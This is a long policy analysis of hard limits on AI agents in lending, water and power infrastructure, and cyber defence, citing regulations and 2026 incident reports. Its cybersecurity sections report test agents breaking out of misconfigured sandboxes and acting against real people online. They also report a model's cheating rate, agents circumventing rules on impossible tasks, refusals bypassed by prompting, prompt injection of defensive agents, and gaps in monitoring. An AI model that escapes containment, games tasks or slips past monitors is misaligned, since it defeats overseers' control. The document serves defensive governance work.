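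The accountable firm is usually clear, because British and EU regulators both leave responsibility with the firm that uses the agents. Inside the firm, it can still be unclear whether the team that runs the retrieval agent or the team that runs the decision agent is responsible. The simplest fix is to make one person responsible for the whole process and give that person the authority to stop it. The EU AI Act requires such an override for high-risk uses such as credit scoring.

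### Agents that each pass their own checks

A group of agents can also produce an unlawful result even when each one has followed its rules. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. The three work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, but the paper doesn't represent the bank's views.

In their example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so the lender's estimates for it are less certain. Each agent lowers an applicant's score by a penalty for uncertainty:

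cautious score = estimated score − *λs*

Here *s* is the uncertainty and *λ* is how cautious the agent is. The compliance check tests whether applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision, and every agent always passes. In an invented example, estimated scores in both groups average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and the pass mark is 640. If the penalty is 10 points for the group with long histories and 30 for the other, the lender approves 50% of the first group and about 34% of the second. The lender may be breaking fair-lending law where that law covers discriminatory effects as well as intent.

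This proves that the check is inadequate, but a single agent with the same penalty would produce the same gap. A chain of agents shows the joint effect better. Suppose applicants must pass an identity agent, a fraud agent and a credit agent, and the lender allows a gap of up to ten percentage points at each. Each agent passes 95% of one group and 88% of the other, a gap of seven points. If the decisions are independent, 86% of the first group and 68% of the second pass all three. The overall gap is about 18 points, even though each agent stayed within the limit.

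Permissions can combine in the same way. One agent at the water company might add new suppliers to the approved list once their paperwork is complete, while another pays anyone on the list. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let a fraudster with good paperwork get paid without any employee noticing. Accountants have long split such duties between two people. Splitting them between two agents that run the same model and read the same emails gives much less protection, because one deceptive email could fool both.

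de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want lenders to monitor the whole population of agents as well as each one. One of their measures compares the results that a group of agents produces with the results the lender expected:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It ranges from 0 to ln 2. An *M*₂ of 1 means the results match expectations exactly. In one purpose-built simulation, this kind of monitoring raised an alarm earlier than waiting for a prohibited outcome did.

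The measure would need careful tuning. If a lender expected its agents to approve 50% of applicants and they approved 40%, *M*₂ would still be about 0.993, so an alarm set at 0.95 would miss a change that affected one applicant in ten. The score also depends on the lender's expectations. If these were based on years of unfair approvals, agents that continued the pattern would score a perfect 1. A direct limit on the gap in approval rates between groups is cruder but harder to get around.

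Trading agents can cause instability in a similar way. Suppose 20 funds each have an agent that holds $50 million of the same share and sells half if the price falls 5%. Each $25 million sale is within the fund's limits, but after a 5% fall all 20 agents try to sell at once, and $500 million of orders reaches a market that might normally trade $400 million in a day. The price then falls further and may set off other agents. Even one firm can move prices by itself, as Knight did in 37 stocks where its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

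A lender can add up the decisions of its own agents, but a broker can't see what other firms' agents are about to do. The exchange therefore has to do the checking, and it can pause trading after a sharp fall. Instant payments have no such pause. If many banks' agents moved their customers' savings out of the same troubled bank on the same morning, the money could be gone before anyone added up the withdrawals.

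## Applying the gates to power, water and other physical infrastructure

Hospitals and fire crews still need water while engineers look for a fault, so a water company can't halt supply the way an exchange can pause trading after a sharp fall. A gate that blocks every doubtful command therefore isn't automatically safe.

### How equipment differs from office software

A command to equipment can be safe at one speed and destructive at another. Suppose an agent closes a valve on a main in which water is moving at 1.5 metres per second. If the valve takes a minute to close, little happens. If it slams shut, a pressure wave travels back up the pipe, and the pressure rises by:

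Δ*P* = *ρ* × *a* × Δ*v*

Here *ρ* is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), *a* is the speed of the wave (roughly 1,000 metres per second in many pipes) and Δ*v* is the change in the water's speed. The result is 1.5 million pascals, or about 15 bar. This is several times the usual pressure in a town's water mains and could burst a pipe. A gate that checks only whether the agent may close the valve would allow both commands, and reopening the valve afterwards would not repair a burst pipe.

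Some decisions also have to happen faster than a language model can answer. Equipment that protects a power line typically disconnects a fault within about a tenth of a second, while an agent that consults a model in a distant data centre may wait several seconds for a reply. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries warn that AI may not meet the time limits of such equipment, which matters most when the AI takes part in control.

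### From read-only advice to automatic control

The safest way to use an agent is to send it a copy of the data, because an agent that has only a copy can't start a pump, even if an attacker tells it to. The nine agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI can analyse it without a standing connection back in.

In one of the agencies' fictional examples, a company wants a model to predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The model only reads data and makes recommendations, but it can still do harm, for instance by prompting staff to replace sound parts or by raising so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. The company therefore requires false alarms to be rare.

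With more access, an agent could put recommendations on the operator's screen, then change settings an engineer has approved, and finally change them by itself within a fixed range. CISA and its partners advise limiting this last kind of access, active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

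Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, offer a fuller scheme with four modes of oversight:

| Mode | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring or rerouting a service |
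| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the points at which people take over | Large outages and other crises |

As with autonomy levels, one system may need several modes. The reservoir agent could run under supervision on an ordinary night but need approval to restore supply after a burst main. In a drought, people would decide which districts get water first, and the agent would work within that decision.

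Sharma and Pursiainen also match the modes to sectors. For energy, they recommend supervision or approval, with people in command during large outages. For water and digital infrastructure, they recommend supervision of routine inspections and approval for decisions that affect safety or continuity of service. Their recommendations for transport and food are similar. They recommend approval by default for hospitals, but let spacecraft run automatically because direct human action is often impossible. This mapping mostly concerns robots, such as drones that inspect transmission towers, so it is a rough guide to software that runs pumps. They based it on earlier literature and argument, and did not test which mode prevents the most accidents.

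The difficult cases are decisions that are both dangerous and urgent. The stakes in stopping a blackout from spreading are high enough that the decision would normally need approval, but the grid could fail before anyone read the request. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there if the system's design and safeguards assure safety. The automation doesn't have to be a language model, though. CISA and its partners note that some controllers already run small predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads, and that language models are typically used in the business network.

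### A separate safety function

A safety function keeps equipment within limits regardless of what commands the control system sends. It usually has its own sensor, very simple logic and a direct way to act. For example, a float in a tank can trip a switch that starts a pump, with no computer involved. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

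Suppose the water company gives one of its pumps these limits, which are invented for illustration:

- The pump can't run if there is too little water at its inlet.
- It stops if the outlet pressure passes 8 bar.
- It can't start more than six times an hour.
- If the reservoir falls to 30% full, the pump returns to the old fixed schedule and ignores the agent.

The agent can't read or change these settings over the network. An engineer has to visit the station and turn a key.

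An incident in Oldsmar, Florida, illustrates the value of fixed limits. In February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setting for the town's water rose from 100 parts per million to 11,100 before staff corrected it. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* describes this as a cyberattack, but a former city manager later suggested that an employee had changed the setting by mistake. A fixed ceiling on the dose would have blocked the change in either case, and it would block the same change by an AI agent.

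The pump's limits would stop some failures but not others:

| What goes wrong | Do the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts the pump with no water at the inlet | Yes |
| An attacker takes over the agent and demands a dangerous pressure | Yes, unless the attacker can also change the limits |
| The agent loses its connection and sends no commands | Yes, once the reservoir falls to 30% |
| A faulty gauge shows a full reservoir | Only if the safety function has its own gauge |
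| The agent keeps the reservoir at 31% every night | No, though a large fire could then leave the town short |
| The agent starts the pump six times an hour for months | No, though the motor may wear out early |
| Agents at thousands of sites start pumps at the same moment | No |

The fourth row matters more than it seems to. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command at each station on one night in 1,000, and the safety function fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, they coincide at a given station on one night in 100,000, or about once every seven years across the company's 40 stations. Now suppose one in 20 of the dangerous commands comes from a faulty gauge that the safety function also uses. The safety function will miss all of those, so a dangerous command will get through about once every 14 months. Giving the safety function a second gauge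 would therefore probably improve safety more than making the agent slightly better.

Attackers can also target the safety function. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had a physical key to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. An agent with broad access to engineering computers could find the same weakness, so the company should keep the safety function off any network the agent can reach.

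A float switch, like the payment system that rejects unlisted accounts, is much easier to test than a language model. But someone has to know the dangerous limit in advance and express it as a simple measurement. This works for pressure and temperature, but less well for deciding which district to cut off.

### When permitted commands destabilise a network

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with, because no single station does anything wrong. Suppose many utilities buy the same agent, and at midnight, when electricity gets cheaper, it starts 10,000 pumps that each draw 200 kilowatts. Demand jumps by 2,000 megawatts. Generators slow down when demand exceeds supply, and the grid's frequency begins to fall at this rate:

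rate of fall = *f* × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the shortfall in power and *S* is the capacity of the running generators. *H* measures inertia as the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. For an invented grid with *f* = 50 hertz, *S* = 30,000 megawatts and *H* = 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.42 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would fall by 1 hertz in 2.4 seconds, at which point many European grids start cutting off customers automatically.

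Real grids keep reserves that respond within seconds, usually enough to cover the sudden loss of their largest power station. A reserve of 1,200 megawatts would cover only 60% of this grid's jump. Every pump is within its limits, and nobody has time to approve anything.

The simplest remedy is to make each agent wait a random time before it starts a pump. If the 10,000 starts are spread over half an hour, demand rises by about 67 megawatts a minute, which power stations can follow. Great Britain already requires private car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default. The rule applies to the charger, so it works whether a timer, a person or an agent gives the command.

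The alternative is to limit combined demand, but only the grid operator can see it, just as only an exchange sees every firm's orders. Failures can also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another, and Sharma and Pursiainen single out electricity and communications as the networks through which they often escalate. For example, a blackout stops water pumps, and if communications also fail, engineers may be unable to find out which pumps have stopped.

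### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. High-risk systems are legal, but they have to meet requirements, including ones for accuracy, records and human oversight.

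The definition of "safety component" is important here, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed it in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety purposes such as performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

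The reservoir agent is a borderline case. Its purpose is to save electricity, which counts as efficiency, but its failure could leave a town without water. The company could argue that the pump's fixed limits would take over before that happened. A good safety function might therefore exempt the agent from the high-risk rules. That is partly reasonable, because the danger is smaller. But the agent could still wear out motors or help destabilise the grid, and nobody would have to assess it.

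The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so a developer can't escape the rules just by adding a person to approve its actions. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Splitting the reservoir agent into a forecaster and a pump controller therefore wouldn't avoid the rules either.

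Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk agent to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output and stopping it in a safe state. This is much weaker than requiring approval for each dangerous command. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes a little further by calling, "where appropriate", for built-in constraints that the system can't override, which is close to a separate safety function. But a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create duties of its own.

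The biggest gap is that, under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to infrastructure, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. For now, the EU AI Act requires a declaration from the provider, which is weaker than a certificate from an independent examiner.

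A company, such as a water utility, can take on the provider's duties if it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job. The European Union's amendment then requires the original developer to hand over technical documentation, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless the developer has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers have an obvious reason to state this, and the utility would then have to assess an agent it can barely examine.

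None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private water company could install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without an assessment, although switching to a new model version might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

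### American laws and grid rules

Montana has a law specifically about AI-controlled infrastructure, but it requires very little. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control an infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised framework such as NIST's. They write the policy after the system is in use, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act doesn't require them to submit the policy to anyone and sets no penalty for failing to write one.

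The original bill was much closer to a hard gate. It would have required facilities to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed that requirement.

The definitions weaken the remaining duty further. An AI system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but the Montana Legislature didn't define that phrase. It also excluded cybersecurity software, systems for narrow procedural tasks, and tools that give information or recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy. The last exclusion might exempt an agent that tells an engineer which pump to start.

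The rest of the Act could make stricter gates harder to introduce. State and local governments may restrict the private use of computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and restrictions include tests and permits. Requiring a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure counts as a compelling interest, but a city that wanted to certify agents before they could run a privately owned waterworks would have to justify going beyond a risk policy.

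A 2024 California law instead requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The analysis may produce useful information, but the law sets no conditions for connecting an AI agent to equipment such as a pump.

The federal principles that CISA published in December 2025 have much better technical content. They recommend that companies test AI away from live equipment first, log its actions under its own identity, and set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people. They also recommend that companies ask suppliers where AI is embedded in their products and insist on being able to turn it off, since some industrial devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection. The principles are voluntary, as is the six-agency guidance on agents that followed in May.

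The bulk power grid already has mandatory reliability standards, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved in the United States by federal regulators. They require grid companies to restrict who and what can connect to important control systems, and to staff key real-time control posts with people who hold a NERC certificate. NERC wrote these rules for people and ordinary software, but they also work as gates on AI. An agent can't hold an operator's certificate, so it can't fill the post alone. But a certified operator who accepts every one of the agent's recommendations would satisfy the staffing rule. The standards also don't cover most local distribution networks, where many of the 10,000 pumps would connect.

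### Which systems count as critical

Any law on critical infrastructure has to define the term, and the American definition, which dates from 2001, is very broad. It covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The government has since divided them into 16 sectors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, found that these sectors include casinos, hotels, vanpools and perfume makers. By its reading of government figures, three of the sectors account for more than half of the US economy, although the sectors may overlap.

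The breadth made sense for its original purpose of helping companies and agencies share information about threats, but much less sense for regulation. Mercatus argues that officials would have to choose their own priorities, companies wouldn't know whether a rule covered them, and a bill meant for power grids could end up regulating driverless taxis. Mercatus wants Congress to adopt a short list of "systemically important" infrastructure, an idea a congressional commission proposed in 2020.

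This criticism is largely right, but a short list can cover too little, as one of Mercatus's own examples shows. In May 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. A rule that covered only pumps and valves would have left out the billing system. The EU's list would also miss this case, since it doesn't include petrol, and even if it did, a billing system is hardly a safety component.

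A cloud service or a supplier can be critical in the same way. It may be more useful to list the essential services and have each company work out what those services depend on. A system or supplier is critical if the service would fail before the company could repair or replace it. If the water company has 14 days of chlorine in stock and can find another supplier in five, its current supplier isn't critical. The network that controls its 40 stations is critical if the tanks last seven hours and repairing the network takes two days.

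This test has to be applied by someone with information about more than one company. If one plant supplies chlorine to 50 utilities and an agent there stops production, all 50 will look for another supplier in the same week, and they can't realistically all find one in five days. Similarly, each customer of a cloud provider can be able to replace it even if all of them could not do so at once. Companies would therefore have to report their main suppliers to a regulator, and attackers would want the resulting list.

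### Sector regulators or one AI certifier

A water or electricity regulator is better placed than a general AI certifier to decide what an agent may do to equipment. Its staff know that operating a valve too quickly can burst a water main and that starting 10,000 machines at once can disrupt a power grid. A general certifier would also have few suitable standards to apply. CISA and its partners found that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business systems.

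The EU has moved in this direction for machinery. Its 2026 amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. The EU cited overlapping rules and the specific nature of the sector.

The case for a single certifier is that agents in every sector will run on the same few models. If the water, power and rail regulators each tested whether a malicious email could take over the same agent, they would repeat expensive work and compete for the few people who can do it. Some regulators would probably test badly. Water companies are often small and local, and their regulators may have no AI specialists.

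A central body and the sector regulator could divide the work. The central body would test the model, its harness and its resistance to attack, and publish the results. The regulator would decide which equipment the agent may control, set the fixed limits and check that the safety function is independent. The regulator should have the final say on access, because an agent that passes every general test can still be unsuitable for controlling a particular pump.

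## Applying the gates to cybersecurity agents

An agent that finds the flaws in a water company's network so that engineers can fix them could find the same flaws for a criminal. A gate on the company's agents can't prevent that, because the criminal would run a different agent. Developers therefore restrict who may use their strongest models for security work. A second kind of gate limits what a defensive agent may do on the networks it protects, and a third contains powerful models during testing.

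### Who may use a model with strong cyber skills

By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a programme that gave vetted defenders more access than the public. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help pages for OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

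| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals and organisations for defence; only organisations for penetration testing | Individuals and organisations for defence; only organisations for advanced testing | High-priority defenders, such as governments, health care providers and telecoms companies |
| What the developer checks | Identity, login security and, for penetration testing, evidence of competence | Identity, intended use and account security | The organisation's security history and ethical record |
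| What it withholds | Help with writing attack code, except from approved testing teams | Specialised cyber models, except from approved organisations | A specialised cyber model, except from partners' internal security teams |

Anthropic has three access tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software. Anthropic says it suits most infrastructure operators, so the water company would probably apply for this tier. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, for up to 75 people per organisation. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. All three tiers still prohibit mass destruction of data, physical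 damage and extortion.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, at different levels of access. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

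Daybreak Blue switched off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining refusals came from the model's own training. A trained refusal isn't a hard gate, because it relies on the agent to restrict itself, and someone may get past it with the right prompts. The hard gate is the account check that keeps most people from using GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI has since added another by requiring Daybreak Red customers to get separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

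These restrictions also hinder defenders. Many have met high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks can slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access requests in two days and Red Team Access requests in two weeks, but high demand has pushed Red Team decisions past that target.

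Some defenders may be refused access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included among its reasons for refusal the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access. A hospital could therefore be refused because of the country it is in. Anthropic and OpenAI can also withdraw access at their sole discretion. Under OpenAI's contract, a customer that misuses its access must cover third parties' claims without the usual limit on liability.

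In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that the EU should depend less on American models. They cite the June directive that led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. This is good evidence that access can end suddenly, but it doesn't show that Europe could build an equally good replacement.

Developers can also let more people use a model while restricting what they can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, customers with Enterprise plans can use the model to scan their own code and get suggested fixes. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company that wants its software repaired usually doesn't need a working attack on it.

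A more basic limit of vetting is that it mostly examines the customer, not the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body and would presumably pass any background check, but agents it was testing still acted against real people online. Google had more than 650 partners in September, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), and offers them Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The cyber version may behave much better, but Google can't find out by checking a hospital's security history. Vetting also does nothing about open-weight models.

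### Which defensive actions people can approve in advance

Once a defender has a model, someone must decide what it may do when it detects an attack. The main considerations are how many people the response affects, whether the defender can undo it, and who owns the system.

| Action | Likely harm if the alarm is false | Could the defender approve it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff | Wasted time | Yes |
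| Isolating one office computer | One person can't work | Yes, with a cap on how many and a list of exempt machines |
| Blocking one outside address | A supplier or customer may lose contact | Yes, for a limited time |
| Blocking a whole supplier or network | Orders, records or remote repairs may stop | Rarely |
| Disconnecting a whole site | An essential service may fail | No, except under a detailed emergency plan |
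| Changing a system that someone else owns | Damage the defender can't see or repair | No, because only the owner can agree to it |

The last row includes striking back at the computer an attack comes from. That computer often belongs to another victim, and it could be running a clinic's systems.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a paper for Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, proposes rules for cybersecurity agents in energy systems and smart grids. Under the first of its four principles, bounded autonomy, each operator would write down an "autonomy envelope" that sets out the actions the agent may take without asking, the equipment it may not alter automatically, the time limit on its actions, and the safe state it returns to if its sensors or rules fail. For example, the agent could not automatically alter the devices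 that protect power lines from faults, except under emergency authority.

Their second principle sets the point at which the agent must involve a person. It does so if any of these is true:

*t* > *T*, or *C* < *C*₀, or *R* > *R*₀, or *X* > *X*₀

Here *t* is how long the agent has been acting alone, *C* is its confidence that the attack is real, *R* is the estimated risk and *X* is the estimated effect on outsiders. The operator and its regulator choose the limits *T*, *C*₀, *R*₀ and *X*₀. If any value crosses its limit, the agent must ask for authorisation or continue with fewer powers.

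Because one breach is enough, high confidence can't justify a response that would cut off a neighbouring utility. This avoids the weakness of He and Yu's weighted score, in which low values can hide one extreme risk. The details need work, though, because Yazdinejad and colleagues list deception, such as leading an attacker to a fake system, both among the actions an agent might take automatically and among those that should trigger a request to a person.

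The third principle is that outsiders must be able to audit the agent's decisions. Its logs should link each event to the agent's assessment and action, record which versions of the model and rules it used, and resist tampering. The fourth is coordination across borders, including notices to affected neighbours, shared standards for envelopes and audits, and agreed communication channels. The water company could apply this principle within its own country by agreeing with the power company which connections either may cut and whom to call first.

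The paper bases its principles on an argument and a deliberately simplified scenario about one substation. Yazdinejad and colleagues didn't build or test an agent, and they describe fully agentic defence as still largely conceptual. Their principles are therefore more useful as a list of decisions an operator must make than as proof that any particular setting is safe.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on July 24 that is consistent with most of this. Like the six agencies' guidance from May, it recommends minimal permissions, step-by-step increases in autonomy and approval for high-impact actions. The agency also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. The advice followed OpenAI's disclosure of its testing incident, which is evidence of what an attacking agent can do. The agency thinks defensive agents could greatly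 strengthen defence, but its advice includes no data on how well they perform.

### When approval is too slow

A strict rule that an engineer must approve an agent's actions could make a network less safe. Suppose malicious software infects one computer, and the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes. If the engineer on call takes 40 minutes to answer, 16 computers will be infected by then. An agent that isolated the first computer within seconds would have stopped the spread, provided it had identified the right one.

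Yazdinejad and colleagues call this mismatch a "governance latency gap". In their example, a smart grid has only milliseconds to cut off a compromised substation before failures spread, but the procedures regulators expect take minutes at best.

Millisecond response times are a weak argument for giving an AI agent this power. Ordinary protective equipment already disconnects electrical faults without AI, and does so much faster than an agent that has to query a remote language model. In most cases the realistic choice is between an agent that responds in seconds and a person who responds in minutes. The operator could shorten the human response time by paying for a night shift. If someone responded within five minutes, the infection in the example would have reached one or two computers instead of 16.

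It's also unclear how often approval is the cause of delay. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that its agents' unauthorised activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, so better detection would have helped far more than faster permission. But those agents weren't trying to outpace a defender, so the case is weak evidence about a deliberate attack.

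Csernatoni and Pawlak cite AISI tests that give a better idea of what such an attack could involve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, but it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. The tests measured skill rather than speed, but the results suggest that active defence is worth having. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend that the EU invest in AI defences and adopt a strategy for real-time monitoring.

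The formula for suspending an agent over a reported weakness, *qh* > *c*, can also help decide when a defensive agent should act before anyone answers. Here *q* is the chance that the alarm is real, *h* is the extra damage an attack would do during the wait, and *c* is the harm from being disconnected for that time.

To take an example with invented figures, suppose the wait is half an hour and one alarm in ten is real. Isolating a billing clerk's computer costs $50 in lost work and could prevent $20,000 of damage. The expected saving is $2,000, so the agent should isolate it. Disconnecting a whole hospital might cost the equivalent of $300,000, including delayed treatment, and prevent $1 million of damage. The expected saving is only $100,000, so the agent should wait.

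If there were a 90% chance that the attack was real, an agent using the same formula would disconnect the hospital. There are still good reasons to ask a person first. Attacks that serious are rare, so nobody can check whether the agent's "90%" is right nine times in ten. The formula also requires a number for the harm from delayed treatment, which hospital managers may reasonably refuse to give. A doctor might also know of a less drastic response that protects patients better.

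### A hospital and a substation

Suppose a hospital's defensive agent detects signs at 3:00 a.m. that a billing computer is infected. The network control software, which the agent can't change, confirms that the computer isn't on the list of clinical machines and that the agent has isolated fewer than five machines in the past hour. So it disconnects the computer, and the agent messages the engineer on call.

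At 3:20 the agent finds signs of infection on a dozen more computers and asks to cut the hospital off from all outside networks. This could stop an attacker from stealing records, but it would stop laboratory results from arriving and might prevent doctors from opening records stored elsewhere. The request goes to the hospital's duty manager and a senior doctor. While they decide, the agent may block suspicious addresses for an hour and isolate the billing department, but it must leave the wards connected.

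People approved the first response months earlier, when the hospital's managers, doctors and engineers had time to work out which wards depend on which machines and to rehearse the plan. At 3:00 a.m. the network software only has to check that the situation matches what they agreed.

They also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. The billing computer should stay isolated, because reconnecting it could restart the infection, but the hospital should stay connected, because cutting it off could endanger patients. A single time limit that cancelled every automatic action would reconnect the billing computer.

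"Disconnecting a substation" can mean cutting its computers off from the network or switching off the electricity that passes through it. In Yazdinejad and colleagues' scenario, the agent may isolate affected parts of the network, but a person must authorise physical switching. That seems right, but network actions also differ in risk. Isolating one laptop at the substation is much like isolating the billing computer, while cutting the whole site's data link could leave the control room unable to see or operate the site's equipment. Cutting that link should need approval too, unless engineers have shown that the site can run safely by itself.

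### Where rules agreed in advance fail

The hospital's plan depends on an accurate list of machines. If someone moves a billing computer to an operating theatre and nobody updates the list, the agent may isolate it during surgery. The network software should therefore treat any unrecognised machine as clinical, although this also gives an attacker's machine some protection.

The thresholds can also fail if they rely on the agent's own estimates, as the reservoir agent's forecast did. Counting isolated machines and looking up their owners is cruder, but ordinary software can do it without the agent's judgement.

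A cap on isolations creates a harder problem, because the agent has to stop after five machines even during a real outbreak that has reached 50. But without a cap, the agent could shut down the hospital one computer at a time, perhaps because an attacker set off false alarms. The hospital can reduce this problem with a second plan that allows more isolations for an hour after a manager activates it, but still exempts the wards. The manager then gives one approval instead of dozens, though someone still has to be awake to give it.

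Defensive agents are also unusually exposed to prompt injection, because their job includes reading material that attackers wrote. The hospital should assume that an attacker may one day control its agent, and should not give the agent any power that an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. This is the best argument for not letting the agent disconnect whole sites, even when it could act faster than any person.

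Some attacks won't match any plan. The agent must then alert people and take only the smallest steps it is allowed, so the defence will be slow. Audits can help the hospital improve the plan afterwards, but they can't restore treatment that patients missed.

### Containing models during tests

After the 2026 testing incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI promised stronger containment for tests in which models run without their usual safeguards.

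OpenAI temporarily slowed its work and paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write. It also designed its network controls so that breaking one component shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

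The monitoring starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore keep going for up to an hour after the system detects a problem, far too long to stop an action that takes seconds. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so the company will always have a financial reason to reduce it.

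Anthropic described a faster gate on August 31. In its own cyber evaluations, software now looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

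- **No internet by default.** The sandbox may connect only to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- **An escape test first.** The model tries to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and must stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task.** The tester confirms that the challenge has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for ways around the rules.
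- **Explicit limits.** The prompt tells the model not to use the internet. It doesn't merely claim that there is no connection, which is what misled the models in Anthropic's incidents.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits ends the exercise if the model crosses them.

The practices suit the failures well because misconfigured environments caused most of them. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found more misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

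AISI had given its agents internet access to measure what they could do with an attacker's resources. It promised to make testers justify internet access, to monitor evaluations as they run, and to limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could reach. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Google and Meta don't seem to have published comparable commitments.

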